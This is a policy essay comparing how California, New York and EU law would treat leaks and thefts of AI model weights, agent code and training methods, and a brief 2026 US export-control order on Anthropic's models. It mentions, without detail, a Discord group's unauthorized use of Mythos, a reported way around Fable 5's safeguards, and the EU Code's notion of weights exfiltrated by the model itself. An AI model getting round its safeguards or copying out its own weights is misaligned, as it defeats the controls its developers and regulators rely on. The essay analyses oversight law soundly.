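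The New York State Senate's text uses California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, including the requirement of death or bodily injury. It also requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights. The main difference is the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

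An earlier version would have covered much more. According to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, its definition of a "safety incident" included events that merely suggested a model could cause critical harm, such as unauthorized access to weights, failures of a developer's controls and any "unauthorized use" of the model. Under that wording, a developer might have had to report a theft of weights before anyone was hurt, and perhaps the Discord group's use of Mythos.

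There were reasons to narrow the definition. "Unauthorized use" could include a customer who shares a password, and a regulator who received thousands of such reports might miss the important one. Developers also benefit from having the same definition in both states. But legislators could have excluded the trivial cases and still covered the theft of weights.

### The European Union: five days, with a doubtful definition

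The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires these developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees such models, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

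The act defines a serious incident by the harm that results, without specifying which assets are involved. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, quotes the definition as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

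Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the law. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a research and advocacy group, gives developers that sign the Code five days to report "a serious cybersecurity breach", which includes the exfiltration of weights. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

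The Code defines exfiltration as access to, or transfer of, a model's "weights or associated assets" from secure storage by the model itself or by someone without permission. It doesn't define "associated assets", which might mean only the files needed to run the model or might also include its training code.

It is also unclear whether a theft of weights counts if nobody has suffered harm. The Code gives the act's definitions priority over its own, and the act requires harm. A company could therefore argue that the five-day deadline applies only when a theft has led to a death or one of the other harms. But those harms already have their own deadlines, so a separate deadline for breaches would then add little. The drafters probably meant developers to report a theft of weights even if it had not yet hurt anyone.

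Official guidance does not settle which leaks count as incidents. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidelines on serious incidents cover high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but not the duty in Article 55. The Commission published a reporting form for general-purpose models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. According to Latham & Watkins, the Code leaves the criteria for reporting open. A cautious company would probably report a theft, especially since a report is not an admission of wrongdoing under the Code.

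The AI Office might also learn of the theft through an update to the risk report that developers give it for each model. Developers must update this report if new events seriously undermine their reasons for calling the risks acceptable. The Code's examples of such events include a "near miss", which could have become a serious incident but didn't. A theft of dangerous weights would seem to qualify, though the update could take much longer than five days to arrive.

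Europe's rules on protecting assets are more detailed than either state's. The act requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Recital 115, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, suggests that developers could achieve this by securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets". This is a rare mention of methods in the three laws' security provisions, but a recital explains a law and does not create a duty by itself.

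The Code's specific measures mostly protect weights. Developers must keep a list of every device that stores them, encrypt them, check the backgrounds of people who might get access, and restrict the interfaces through which someone could extract them. They must also say which attackers they aim to stop, which must include insiders, as well as outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Anthropic's policy excludes insiders with access to systems that process weights, so it appears to cover less than the Code requires.

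The Code's security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. If open-weight models stay only several months behind the best closed models, a developer may be allowed to drop these protections before its model is a year old. The exemption makes sense if a thief wants the most capable model available, since the thief could download a better one for free. But a model that is less capable overall may still be better at one dangerous task.

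### Five events under the three laws

The table applies these definitions to five events. It assumes that each law covers the developer and the model, and it treats New York's act as if it were already in force.

| Event | California | New York, from 2027 | European Union, under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone leaks closed frontier weights, with no known harm | No | No | Probably yes, within five days. Doubtful because the act's definition requires harm |
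| Claude Code leak, March 2026 | No | No | Probably not. Doubtful because agent code might be an "associated asset" |
| Exposure of Anthropic's unpublished files, March 2026 | No | No | No |
| Unauthorized use of Claude Mythos, April 2026 | No | No | Probably not. Doubtful because it might be a "serious cybersecurity breach" |
| Theft of a training method | No | No | Probably not. Doubtful because training code might be an "associated asset" |

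The Claude Code leak does not fit the Code's definition well, even if agent code is an associated asset, because Anthropic made the files public by mistake and nobody took them from secure storage.

Cybersecurity shares fell after Fortune reported on Anthropic's exposed files. New York's act does not count a fall in share value as property damage, so even a much larger fall would not have made the exposure reportable. Separate privacy laws might require a company to report an exposure like this if the files contained personal information.

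The Mythos case depends on what "access" means. The Discord group only sent prompts, so in ordinary language it had access to the model but not to its weights. A lawyer could argue for a broader meaning, but that wouldn't change the result in either state, because nobody reported an injury. The result in Europe would be much clearer if the group had used Mythos for a serious cyberattack, since the Code gives cyberattacks as an example of a reportable breach.

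A stolen training method is the easiest loss to keep quiet. Neither state's law would require OpenAI to report a theft like the one from its staff forum in 2023. The laws would probably not apply even if the thief used the method to train a dangerous model, because a developer must report only incidents involving its own models. Under trade-secret law, the developer can sue the thief and prosecutors can bring charges, as they did against Linwei Ding over Google's files, but the victim doesn't have to report the theft.

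Reporting rules protect personal data more strongly. South Korean law set a deadline for Anthropic to report the exposure of business accounts in Cathedral's intrusion. None of the three AI laws clearly requires a report about the Slack messages, even if those messages described ways to train better models.

### Export controls on weights and access

A government can also require a company to get permission before an asset leaves the country. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs most American export controls, issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule was mainly about chips, but it also created a category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models that took at least 10^26 calculations to train. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to many countries, with exceptions for companies from the United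 States and close allies. The category did not include weights that a developer had published.

The new category covered the weights but not training methods. A foreign customer who sends a prompt to an American server doesn't receive the weights, so the category did not require a licence for this use.

Companies would have had to comply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, under a new administration, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, so it never enforced the category for closed weights.

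Just over a year later, on 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence for its Mythos and Fable models. The Commerce Department can use this kind of letter, known as an "is informed" letter, to impose a requirement on one company without writing a general rule. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the letter relied partly on a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies important to national security.

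Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed the licence before any export or transfer of the models, including to a foreign person who worked for Anthropic. American export law often treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Anthropic could therefore need a licence to share the models with a French engineer in San Francisco, just as it could for a customer in Paris.

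Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to extend export controls to both AI models and providing access to them. The 2025 rule had already covered weights, at least on paper, so the important change was the control on access. The letter would have affected someone who only typed questions into Fable 5 and never received a file. It does not seem to have covered know-how in general, since the published accounts describe controls on the models and don't mention Anthropic's training code or research notes.

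Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers, presumably because it couldn't check everyone's nationality quickly. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic said the government was worried about a way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for finding software flaws. It called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. Nobody was accusing Anthropic of losing the weights. If its account is right, the government was worried about what people could do with the model through normal access.

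The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) first analysed it, so outsiders could not easily judge its scope. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) said the order appeared to be a significant new use of export controls and raised important questions for American AI more broadly. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the action and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

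Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. He said on X that his department had assessed the risk of diversion, in which the models would reach people who should not have them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. His letter to Anthropic, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), also ended the licence requirement for deemed exports.

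The letter let the government act within days on a risk that the incident laws largely don't cover. But a company can hardly plan for a rule that the government issues without consultation and applies only to that company's products. Export controls also do little about theft, because a thief won't apply for a licence, though they may give prosecutors another charge to bring.

### Should the law cover methods too?

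Lawmakers have good reason to write these laws around weights. Weights are a definite object, and SB 53 defines a weight in a single sentence as a number that training adjusts and that helps turn a model's inputs into outputs. A company can list every copy of its weights and usually tell whether a file contains its model. Stolen weights could also cause severe harm quickly, because the thief doesn't have to build a model first.

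A duty to report stolen methods would be much harder to follow, because ideas also spread without theft. If the law required a report whenever a competitor might have learned something useful, companies would either send constant reports or decide that almost nothing counted. Some might use the reports to accuse employees who had only taken their general skills to a new job.

The argument from severe harm is weaker for laws that require a report only after the harm has happened. If California wants reports of stolen weights because the weights are so dangerous, it should want them while the police still have a chance of finding the thief. A report after a death may help investigators, but it comes too late to prevent the attack.

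Rules that focus on model weights also leave out losses that could matter more over time. If Brass-Gershovich and colleagues or Aschenbrenner are right about the value of training methods, a foreign government's largest gain from an American lab could come from a theft the lab doesn't have to report. Officials might then misjudge how far ahead American companies are, or fail to warn other labs about the same thief.

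Methods can be defined, too. The Code already has developers tell the EU's AI Office about important technical advances, such as new model designs that "materially improve the state of the art" in efficiency or capability. Developers must also describe the techniques they plan to use over the next six months. The office may therefore know about a valuable method before anyone steals it, but the Code doesn't clearly require the developer to report the theft.

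Legislators could use a similar test for a narrow reporting duty. The duty might cover only methods that the developer had already identified as major advances, and only when there was evidence that someone had copied files or broken into a system. Ding's uploads would have been this kind of evidence, though legislators would also have to decide whether know-how about running chips counts as an AI method. A confidential report to a security agency would protect the developer's reputation and avoid publicizing which methods were worth stealing.

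The list of major advances would itself be worth stealing, so developers and regulators would need to guard it. The duty would also miss people who take only what they remember, because they leave no download for investigators to find and the developer can't report a theft it doesn't know about.
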